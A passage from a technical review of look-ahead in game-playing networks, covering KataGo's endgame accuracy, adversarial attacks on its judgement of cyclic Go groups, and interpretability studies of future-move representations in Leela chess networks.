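The first case is consistent with distance making positions harder to judge. The second and third involve *ishinoshita* or a similar pattern, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays into the empty space to capture stones in return. Shih and colleagues suspect that the network misjudged the second because such patterns were too rare in its training. Seven problems, chosen because they are interesting, are not enough to tell which explanation is more common.

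The study does not report how accuracy varies with solution length. Its network would be well suited to measuring this, because the value head estimates the chance that the group becomes safe within d moves, for many values of d. Comparing those estimates with the proved solutions would show how many moves ahead the network can recognise a living group.

The number of positions a solver searches is a poor measure of the solution's length. In *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (2021), which introduced the search method, one problem took 90,000 positions with one network and 7,483 with another. On a different problem, the first network found the solution in 95,163 positions, while the second failed to find it within the limit. The search effort therefore depends heavily on how well the network's move rankings fit the problem.

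### Endgames with exact solutions

The best measurements of a raw KataGo network against perfect play come from the end of the game. By then each player has secured most of their territory, and only small battles remain at the borders. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used positions in which these battles are independent. A solver can analyse each battle separately and combine the results to find perfect play in endgames longer than 60 moves.

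The researchers started with 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so even a small mistake loses the game. The second set contains modified versions of these problems, which have the same local values but separate the battles more clearly. For the third set, the researchers took nine of the modified problems, had the solver play winning moves to the end, and used the positions along the way. The fourth set consists mostly of smaller endgames made from parts of a single problem, C.11.

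The researchers tested a weak KataGo network with 6 blocks and a strong one with 18 blocks, and counted a move as correct if it achieves the best possible result. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Correct moves (%) | Positions | Weak, raw | Strong, raw | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 73.6 |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 77.3 |
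| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 98.3 |
| Parts of C.11 | 371 | 95.8 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.7 |

The strong raw network finds a correct move in about 60% of the full problems and in 94% of the positions from games in which the solver has already played part of the endgame. The first figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way because there are only 22 full problems, but the gap is too large to be chance. It at first looks like a strong effect of length.

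However, the shorter endgames are also easier in another way. Husna and Müller point out that many positions in the last two sets have between 4 and 10 winning moves, while the full problems have only one or two. The shorter endgames also have fewer contested points, and so fewer tempting wrong moves. A network that narrowed its choice to 12 plausible moves and then picked one at random would be right 8% of the time with one winning move and 67% of the time with eight, without looking any further ahead.

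In most of the positions from the last two sets, one type of move has a higher incentive than all others, where incentive measures how much a move improves the player's position. A move with the best incentive always achieves the best result, but other moves may achieve it too, so requiring the best incentive is a stricter test than requiring the best result. The table gives the raw networks' accuracy on these positions by both tests.

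| Raw network's accuracy (%) | Perfect games, best result | Perfect games, best incentive | Parts of C.11, best result | Parts of C.11, best incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 77.8 | 56.6 | 95.3 | 55.1 |
| Strong network | 92.6 | 82.4 | 100 | 72.8 |

Under the ordinary standard, both networks do better on the parts of C.11. Under the stricter one, the strong network does worse on them, and the weak network does about equally well on both sets. The C.11 positions therefore seem easier in large part because more moves are good enough. The stricter standard corrects for this only imperfectly, since KataGo's training doesn't reward choosing the move with the best incentive when another move also wins.

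To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to compare positions with the same number of winning moves but different amounts of play remaining. As a step in this direction, Husna and Müller propose following a narrow winning line from C.11 instead of removing parts of the board. They also suggest measuring difficulty by the number of winning moves. The existing positions are also not independent, because the 126 from perfect games come from only nine problems.

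Search helps much less here than in the chess endgames, where 400 visits removed about 99% of the raw network's mistakes. In the original Go problems, 100 visits reduced the strong network's misses from 42% to 26%. When Husna and Müller increased the search in steps to 102,400 visits, the strong network's accuracy first rose and then fell. In problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. With a large search, KataGo used almost all its visits on the losing move F11 and never identified K1 as winning.

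The right move in such an endgame depends on comparing many small battles that have almost equal values and that the player can take in many orders, so these mistakes differ from missing the end of a ladder. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

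## KataGo's misjudgement of cyclic groups

A mistake in an endgame problem may lose KataGo only one point, but misjudging a cyclic group can make it lose the game by more than 100. *Adversarial policies in Go* publishes six games that KataGo lost this way without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points.

A simple cyclic group is a ring of 16 black stones along the edges of the square from C3 to G7, surrounding nine points. Rings in real games are usually larger and less regular. White stones inside the ring are cut off from White's other stones, so they usually die. But if White also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring is in danger too, and it needs two eyes, a link to another black group, or enough liberties to capture the inner stones first. KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games.

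### A lost game

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the cyclic-adversary, to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). A Go expert on the team analysed in detail one of the program's wins, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

1. White opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo put its own winning chances above 90%.
2. At move 20, White began a tactic that left it with a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, this group was dead.
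3. From move 74, White used these stones to help surround Black. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo into forming an isolated group in the upper left that looped round almost to a full ring, with one stone missing.
4. At move 189, White made the capture unavoidable. Until then, Black could have saved the group with a simple move and won by a huge margin.

The expert thought that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo played on for another 109 moves with no chance of recovering.

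In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly before settling on a loss. The collapse can come long after the decisive mistake. In a game that one of the researchers won against a KataGo-based bot, the ring could no longer be saved at move 189, although it still had several liberties. The bot resigned at move 237, after losing the ring.

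### A weak player that beats KataGo

The cyclic-adversary learned much as KataGo does, but it played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. During its search, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

An earlier adversary used a simpler method, getting the raw network to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new adversary, which learned the attack on cyclic groups.

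With 600 visits per move, the cyclic-adversary won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo's raw network. It won 97.3% when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, KataGo would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, but it is otherwise a weak player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On KGS, an online Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

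Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though both normally play far better than it does. The team's Go expert learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer assistance to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. The expert also beat a leading KataGo bot on KGS in 14 of 15 games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Wu examined Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and found that their policy and value heads also badly misjudged cyclic groups.

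### Wu's explanation

Wu suspects that the error arises because a convolutional network can pass information only from neighbour to neighbour. He suggests that the network has learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone.

This works for a simple chain, such as three black stones on D4, E4 and F4 with all the neighbouring points empty. The stones at the ends touch three liberties each, and the middle stone touches two.

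1. One layer passes a total of 3 from F4 to E4.
2. The next adds the two liberties of E4 and passes a total of 5 to D4.
3. At D4, the network adds the last three liberties and reaches 8, the correct number.

Other totals travel in the opposite direction, so the network can reach the correct count at every stone. The method also works for a branching group, because counting starts at the end of each branch. A real network would also have to account for liberties that touch two stones of the same group.

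Suppose the 16-stone ring described above has four liberties, each touching a different stone, and a running total travels clockwise one stone per step. After one lap, the total is 4. Nothing in it records where it started, so it keeps going and reaches 8 after a second lap. The network that the adversary trained against has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, which allows 80 steps, or five laps and a count of 20. A group with four liberties may be in serious danger, whereas one with 20 is usually safe. The real error need not be this regular, since each layer learns its step separately.

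Eyes could cause the same problem. Wu, posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, gave a simpler version of the explanation, in which the network in effect follows the group in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until it reaches the ends. On a ring, it would count the same eye repeatedly, so a group with one eye could appear to have two and therefore be safe.

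The training data did little to favour a better method. According to lightvector, the simple method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, and when it miscounts, the group often survives anyway. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to recognise them. In professional Go, a notable fight over a large ring occurs only once every few years. Rarity in training may also explain some of Leela's mistakes in chess endgames, but for KataGo there is a specific proposal for what the network learned instead.

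The explanation is still a hypothesis. Wu is more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data are the main causes of the problem, even if some of his details are wrong.

### Breaking the ring

Wu tested part of the hypothesis by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged. He broke the ring but kept the inner stones enclosed and preserved the other important tactical features. The error disappeared across many positions. It made no difference whether the liberties lay mostly outside the ring or between the ring and the inner group.

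Wang and colleagues made similar edits to find out where in the network the error arises. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but left the best moves, the liberties and the fate of every group the same. The change altered the score by at most one point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The clearest differences inside the network were in two or three of the 256 channels at layer 26 of roughly 40. The same channels stood out in a comparison between the original network and a later one that had trained on cyclic groups. In a position where the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no unusual effect on these channels.

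These tests make it very likely that the ring itself triggers the error, but they do not show that the network counts liberties more than once. Showing that would require finding internal values that represent the count and checking whether they grow with each lap around the ring. The channels at layer 26 may also just reflect an error that begins earlier, since the networks before and after the additional training already differed sharply from about layer 21 onward.

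Two details complicate Wu's explanation:

- KataGo's inputs already mark groups with one, two or three liberties, so the network does not need to count when a group is that close to capture. A miscount of eyes could still make such a group look safe.
- In the lost game described above, the ring was one stone short of closing. Totals that pass strictly from stone to stone would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones as connected when the player can easily join them.

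The cyclic-adversary forms rings and wins only on boards of at least 12×12. This fits Wu's view that small rings are harmless, but the reason could also be that a small board leaves less room to surround a ring from both sides.

### The distance to capture

Many of the traps KataGo falls into are short, which suggests that its failure is not simply a matter of not seeing far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues took 25 games that KataGo had lost with relatively little search and found the last move at which it could still have won. The capture came 6.4 moves later on average, counting each stone as a move, and only three moves later in six of the games.

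The raw network loses to even shorter traps. Partway through training, the adversary was beating it by capturing large groups, most of them not cyclic, that the network could have saved until the last moment. The same attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The raw network therefore fails at least partly because of poor static judgement. It rates a group as safe when the group is about to die, although a short calculation would show the danger.

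A search can correct the mistake only if it reaches positions where the capture has happened or where the value head evaluates the danger correctly. Until then, each new evaluation repeats the error. The policy head may also give little weight to the capturing moves. If each move in the capturing sequence received a tenth of the visits to the position before it, a search would need about 1,000 visits to reach the end of a three-move sequence once, and about 100 million for an eight-move sequence.

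Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits in 10 positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and in the six positions where captures were three moves away. The table shows how many times KataGo ranked a winning move first.

| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 selected positions | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 positions, capture after three moves | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

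The one remaining three-move trap still fooled KataGo at one million visits, but not at 2.5 million. So even a very short line can require a very large search when the network directs the search toward other moves.

After further training against opponents with more search, the adversary set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the distance to capture averaged 8.4 moves and was never below five. Even with one billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five tested positions where it had lost with one million.

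Distance to capture thus strongly affects KataGo with search. If Wu's explanation is right, the raw network's error depends on the ring, regardless of whether the capture is three moves away or ten. No published experiment appears to have tested this by keeping the ring fixed and varying the number of moves to capture.

The length of the line may matter more directly in another position, which Wang and colleagues constructed by hand. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can win by linking them and capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black must connect them at once, and a single failure to do so loses the game. KataGo lost 40% of its games as Black against a copy of itself. The researchers suspect that it struggles to follow this simple rule for so long without error. If Black had to answer ten threats and got each one right 95% of the time,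 it would win about 60% of the games, so a small error rate at each move would be enough to explain the result.

### The gift attack

For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the researchers trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. One of them found an attack that needs no ring. They call it the gift attack, because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason:

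1. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both.
2. The adversary takes the two stones by playing a single stone.
3. KataGo would normally recapture that stone. Here, doing so would restore an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids.

The adversary arranges the board so that this exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. As search increased, its win rate fell faster than those of the cyclic adversaries.

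According to Wu, the trap is only two or three moves deep, yet both the policy head and the value head miss it. He therefore disagrees with a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, who suggested that the attack pushes the loss too far into the future for the network to detect. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when he changes the superko rule, even though the rule decides the outcome. The same shape is harmless in most games, so he suspects the network has learned to treat it as harmless everywhere.

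Wu thinks that search corrects this mistake more easily because the trap is so short. But length is probably not the only difference, since some of the cyclic traps also closed within three moves and search still misjudged them after hundreds of thousands of visits. The comparison is rough because those searches used an older network.

### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, Wu set about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from positions with cyclic groups. He chose the positions by hand and included contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As Go players found other kinds of cyclic group, he added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

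Even this small share had a large effect on the raw network. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, a network with 60 blocks won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary without search. The last network with the same architecture before the change had lost all 50 of its games, even with 200 visits. Five months of training that included cyclic positions had corrected many of the errors without adding layers, so the earlier network was evidently deep enough to judge these rings but had not learned how.

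But the improvement did not carry over reliably to new kinds of ring. Each time researchers trained an adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary found another cyclic attack that worked.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before training on cyclic positions | Original | No search | 100 |
| 2022, before training on cyclic positions | Original | 4,096 | 97.3 |
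| May 2023 | Original | No search | 5.9 |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47 |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5 |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27 |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56 |

The results for the first two networks come from Wang and colleagues, and those for the last two from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27%, which *Beyond the Board* reports. The retrained adversaries differ from row to row, so the higher figure for May 2024 does not show that KataGo had become worse. In February 2024, Wu had added positions from the newest cyclic attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. The next adversary used a larger, oblong ring.

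Tseng and colleagues also tried to anticipate new attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In each round of defence, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play.

With 256 visits, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained on. It also kept beating the earlier ones. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. All nine adversaries attacked cyclic groups, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not smoothly transfer what it had learned from one to the next.

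A separately trained adversary was a harder test for the final network, because KataGo had never played against it or its predecessors in the nine rounds. The adversary was trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, yet it won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made new attacks much harder against a large search, but the network's own judgement was still easy to exploit.

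These results are consistent with the recalled-patterns account, in which a network handles familiar types of position and fails on unfamiliar ones. Wu points out that fights over cyclic groups include many distinct tactical cases, some of which seem harder to learn. The ring can have a large eye, a small eye or none, and the stones inside can be alive, dead or undecided. Ordinary self-play explores the corresponding cases for groups without rings but rarely produces the cyclic ones.

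### Changing the architecture

If convolutions cause the error, a network without them, such as a transformer, might avoid it. A transformer does not have to pass totals between neighbouring points, because its attention links distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a 16-layer vision transformer, a type designed for images, to play Go. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of its three games against professionals.

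The transformer had the same weakness. An adversary trained against it won 78% of their games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing cyclic groups. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause and suggest that self-play training may be. Their experiment shows that a network without convolutions can have the weakness, which counts against the part of Wu's explanation that concerns convolutions. The shortage of training examples could still be a cause in both architectures. A transformer could also learn to pass totals between neighbouring stones, although its design does not force it to.

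ResTNet, Ju and colleagues' network that combines convolutions with attention, lost to the original adversary less often than their purely convolutional network did. The researchers took 24 positions with cyclic groups from that adversary's games and had each network play every position 30 times against it. The adversary won 70.44% of the games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet lost fewer games from every position.

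Ju and colleagues also tested how well the networks predict which player will own the points of the ring at the end of the game. The prediction runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a confident mistake gives a squared error of 4 and a neutral prediction of 0 gives an error of 1. The average error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet, so ResTNet did no better on average than if it had always predicted 0. ResTNet's error ranged from almost 0 in one position to 3.19 in another. The convolutional network's error was above 3 in half of the positions, so it was confidently wrong about most of the ring there.

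Both of these networks learned from human games, and neither faced an adversary that had trained against it. Training against the vision transformer raised the adversary's win rate from a few percent to 78%, at a much higher number of visits. ResTNet's advantage over the original adversary might therefore shrink considerably under a new attack.

There appears to be no published test of KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks against a newly trained cyclic adversary. KataGo now supports transformers as well as convolutional networks, so researchers could compare the two under the same training programme.

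## How far ahead future moves are represented inside the network

An accuracy curve shows which moves a network chooses but not how it arrives at them, so researchers have looked inside Leela's T82 network for traces of future moves while it chooses the present one. T82 keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates them at every layer. Its policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

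### Three tests for a future move

Jenner and colleagues reduced 900,000 Lichess puzzles to about 22,500 by keeping only those that Leela solves and the weaker LD2 does not. They also required LD2 to predict the opponent's recorded reply, which keeps the lines close to forced. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the rook move, which is the third ply, should already influence its choice of the knight move.

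Jenner and colleagues use activation patching, the method Du used on Go ladders. They replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from a copy of the puzzle in which one small change, such as an extra pawn, spoils the winning move. They then measure the fall in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives the winning move. Patching the third ply's destination at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first ply's destination and the altered square, averages only 0.55.

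**Attention ablation** tests how information travels between squares by setting chosen attention weights to zero and measuring how the output changes. Each attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which control how much one square receives from the other. In head L12H12, the researchers removed the single weight that carries information from the third ply's destination back to the first ply's. This lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. Other heads mostly connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles longer than three plies, the researchers took the heads that match the piece moving at the third ply and blocked them from carrying information out of that piece's destination. The log odds then fell by at least 1.5 in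 60% of the puzzles, so the network's choice of move often depends on what that piece could do after it arrives.

**Probing**, which Ju and colleagues used to predict the outcome of ladders, can also read future moves from the activations. The researchers give the probe the destination a of the present move, and it estimates the probability that the player's next move goes to square y:

P(y | a) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_a + c).

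Here h_y and h_a are the activations of the two squares, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. After layer 12, the probe identifies the right square in 92% of the test puzzles, although the move is two plies ahead. The same kind of probe reaches only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's own training cannot account for all of its accuracy. The patching and ablation results suggest that the network also uses this information.

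The puzzles are far from typical. The opponent's reply goes to the square the player has just moved to in 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects are generally weaker in puzzles where the reply goes to a different square, and in these puzzles removing the single weight in L12H12 matters less than removing all the others. The results are good evidence that Leela looks ahead to the third ply in difficult, forcing positions, but little evidence of how often it looks ahead in ordinary ones.

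### From the third ply to the seventh

Cruz applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh plies. He used Jenner and colleagues' puzzles for lines of up to five plies and selected another 2,200 puzzles with solutions of exactly seven plies. Like Jenner and colleagues, he calls a ply a "move", so "seven moves ahead" in his summary means only the player's fourth move.

The effects weaken for moves further ahead. Patching the fifth ply's destination noticeably changes the probability of the right first move in most groups of five-ply puzzles. For the seventh ply, the effect is small but not negligible in most groups. Probe accuracy also falls with each further move by the player, and at the seventh ply it is only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh ply is probably near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

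The size of the effect also depends on the squares involved. Cruz numbers the destination squares in order of first appearance. The puzzle with the rook mate on h4 is coded 112 because the knight and the pawn both go to g6 (1) and the rook goes to h4 (2). The table shows how strongly the present choice depends on the last move's destination.

| Last three plies | Three-ply code | Effect of the last destination |
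|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112 | Strong |
| All three moves go to different squares | 123 | Moderate |
| The player moves to the square the opponent has just moved to | 122 | Weak |

The same order holds at the fifth ply. Patching it has a strong effect in lines coded 11223, where the opponent twice captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a new square. It has hardly any effect in lines coded 11233, which end with the player capturing the piece the opponent has just moved. The effect can therefore differ greatly between solutions of the same length. At the seventh ply the order holds only in part, perhaps because the effects are small.

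L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh plies. It responds to the capture pattern in the table's first row whether that pattern occurs at plies one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network has learned one mechanism that works at different distances. In some lines, however, such as those coded 12334, the head carries information from the third ply where Cruz's hypothesis predicts the fifth.

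The network relies on partly different attention heads for mates and other wins. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, while L12H17 matters more when it does not, mainly in puzzles longer than three plies. This may be one reason accuracy can change differently with line length for mates and for other tactics, although Cruz did not compare accuracy on the two.

The opponent's moves are harder to detect. When they go to squares that no other move in the line goes to, patching those squares has no significant direct effect in any group of puzzles. Probes can still read these moves from the activations, so the network represents them but apparently uses them less directly. In one group of five-ply puzzles, the opponent's second reply was harder to read than the player's next move.

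Jenner and colleagues tested only single lines, but rejecting a tempting move requires comparing at least two. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela rated two first moves about equally and strongly favored one continuation after each. Only 609 met all his conditions. When he patched the destination square of the player's next move in one line, the network often became more likely to choose the other line's first move. This suggests that its choice between the lines depends partly on later moves. The effects were smaller than in the single-line tests, and the groups he reports contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

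Cruz also composed positions in which two different first moves lead to mate in two, a type he did not find in the Lichess database. Leela sometimes chose neither move. In one simple position where Leela failed, L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, but only weakly.

Cruz cannot say whether these mechanisms amount to planning or to sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner and p.b. disagreed on the same question about composed problems. A general method of calculation would be expected to reuse one mechanism at several distances, as this network does, but a network that had learned common sequences of sacrifices could do much the same.

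### Why the reach does not predict accuracy

The traces of future moves fade over the same range as accuracy. BT4's implied first-move accuracy drops from about 99% on mates in two to 75% on mates in five, where the mating move comes at the ninth ply. If the network could not look past the seventh ply and relied on shallow rules beyond it, 75% would be surprisingly high. But BT4 is stronger than T82 and may look further ahead, and Cruz did not test the ninth ply, so his results do not show that the traces end at the seventh.

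A more basic problem is that both Jenner and colleagues and Cruz kept only puzzles that Leela solves. This was reasonable, because a network that misses a solution may be calculating some other line, and a researcher would not know which squares to examine. But first-move accuracy in their puzzles is therefore 100% at every length. The weakening traces all come from solved puzzles, so they cannot show at what distance the network begins to fail.

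The selected puzzles also don't show how often look-ahead occurs in the original set. Suppose that in 1,000 seven-ply puzzles, the network's look-ahead reaches the last move in 300, and it solves 270 of these. It also solves 280 of the other 700 because the first move looks natural. Look-ahead then accounts for about half of its 550 correct answers. If LD2 finds 252 of the natural moves and none of the others, the filter leaves 298 puzzles. Look-ahead reaches the last move in 270 of these, or 91%, compared with 30% of the original set.

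Even the results for the fifth and seventh plies are hard to compare directly. To find enough seven-ply puzzles, Cruz let the weak network give the right first move a probability of up to 20%, rather than 5%, and no longer required it to predict the opponent's reply. The longer puzzles may therefore need less look-ahead, and their lines may be less forced. Less forced lines are harder for a probe to predict, however far ahead the network looks. For example, if the network predicts the recorded reply 80% of the time, it predicts all three replies in a seven-ply line in only 51% of puzzles.

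A direct comparison would need a random sample of puzzles of each length, including both those the network solves and those it fails. A researcher could measure how strongly the network represents the last move of each puzzle, then test whether a weak representation predicts failure among puzzles with equally natural first moves. Sandmann and colleagues took a step in this direction by examining puzzles that Leela fails.

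### Solutions that the final layers reject

To find the move that T82 would choose if it stopped after an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues switch off the contributions of all later layers and pass the activations to the usual policy head. This reveals the forgotten puzzles mentioned earlier, in which an intermediate layer ranks the solution first but the final output does not.

In one example, Black has a mate in two. The queen takes on b1 with check, White recaptures, and a rook mates on a1. After the second-to-last layer, the policy head gives the queen sacrifice a probability of 57.0%, far more than any other move. The final layer cuts this to 36.0% and raises a pawn move to b5 from 8.9% to 36.1%. The pawn move loses, and the network's value head puts Black's winning chances at 99.3% after the sacrifice and 0.2% after the pawn move.

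The researchers collected these cases with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, but kept puzzles that Leela forgets. They left out mates in one and required the network to give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones selected in the same way. The solution ends in mate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two. Forgetting also occurs in other Leela networks with 10 or 15 layers.

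The correct first moves are mostly forcing: 76.9% give check and 77.9% capture something. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of cases, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one. Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, partly because the filters select for sacrifices, as they also do among solved puzzles. The unfiltered shares given earlier, 57% for forgotten puzzles and 26% for solved ones, give a fairer comparison.

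Being the top choice at an intermediate layer does not prove that the network has calculated anything. In the mate on a1, the queen's capture already had a probability of 62.9% after the first layer, when the network also favoured other captures. An early layer that likes captures will sometimes hit on a sacrifice by accident. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three tests of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles:

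- Patching the destination of the player's next move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers.
- In 61.6% of the puzzles, removing the single weight in L12H12 mattered more than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
- A probe identified the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The patching and ablation effects were somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles, which the researchers attribute to the right move's lower starting probability. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the solution still ranked first before the final layer, removing that one weight displaced the solution in 29.9%. This is strong evidence that look-ahead had put the solution first in those puzzles.

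All three tests concern the third ply. In a mate in two, this is the mating move, so the traces cover the whole line. In a longer forgotten puzzle, the network may represent the player's next move without computing why the line wins. The evidence that the network fully worked out a solution and then rejected it is therefore strongest for the mates in two, which make up roughly 2,000 of the 8,648 puzzles.

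### Steering against safe moves

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kind of position each layer prefers. They took concepts such as king safety from an old version of Stockfish, which scores each of them with a handwritten formula. If c is the score for one concept, a layer's preference for it is the expected change after its next move:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)],

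where the sum runs over the legal moves m and π(m) is the probability the layer gives to each. Early and middle layers favour threats and an exposed enemy king. Later layers put more weight on protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction that weakens a chosen preference. They calculated this direction from ordinary positions instead of puzzles. The best result came from reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, with the push applied just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, even though the researchers had chosen the strength of the push on a different set. The same method raised whole-line accuracy on the 10,000 puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

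However, steering does more than remove an override. On those 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. The gains included 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. A general push towards aggressive moves will produce some solutions that the network never found, because puzzle solutions tend to be aggressive. The recovery rate is therefore good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the misses, but it does not show that the network had already found all of the recovered solutions.

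The preference probably makes sense in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether Leela's training targets could have favored the wrong moves in the forgotten puzzles. They ran the search that generates these targets, and it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the network's output would have been closer to the target without the final layer. Such positions were probably too rare in training for the network to learn the exceptions.

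### The effect on an accuracy curve

Forgotten puzzles are direct evidence for the competing-preference account. When the network rejects a mate in two that it has already represented, the miss is not caused by a short horizon. Attributing every miss on an accuracy curve to look-ahead that is too short therefore underestimates how far ahead the network represents moves.

The network missed about 1,140 of the 10,000 puzzles. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of the others, 519 in total, which implies that roughly 450 of the misses were forgotten puzzles and 690 were puzzles that no layer solved. About 40% of the missed puzzles were therefore solved at some layer, although a few of those solutions will have been luck.

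The correction to accuracy on short lines is probably small. BT4 misses only about 1% of Lichess mates in two, so rejected solutions could lower its accuracy there by no more than one point. The roughly 2,000 forgotten mates in two come from a search of 900,000 puzzles.

Accuracy could fall faster with length than look-ahead does if the final layers reject more correct moves in longer lines. Suppose look-ahead finds the right move in 98% of mates in two and 90% of mates in four. If the final layers reject 5% of these moves at both lengths, accuracy is 93% and 86%, which is lower than look-ahead but falls about as steeply. If they reject 2% in mates in two and 15% in mates in four, accuracy falls by 19 points, from 96% to 77%, while look-ahead falls by only eight.

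The second pattern is plausible because BT4's signal for the right move weakens as lines get longer, which makes it easier to overturn. But Sandmann and colleagues group their solve rates by puzzle rating, not by length, so it is still unknown whether forgotten puzzles make up a larger share of the misses in long lines.

### Continuations that a model draws

Researchers have to infer the future moves Leela represents from its activations, whereas the video model of Razlighi and colleagues shows future moves in its output. For the double queen sacrifice described earlier, its clip shows both sacrifices and the resulting positions. Anyone can compare such a line with the recorded solution ply by ply, without patching or probes.

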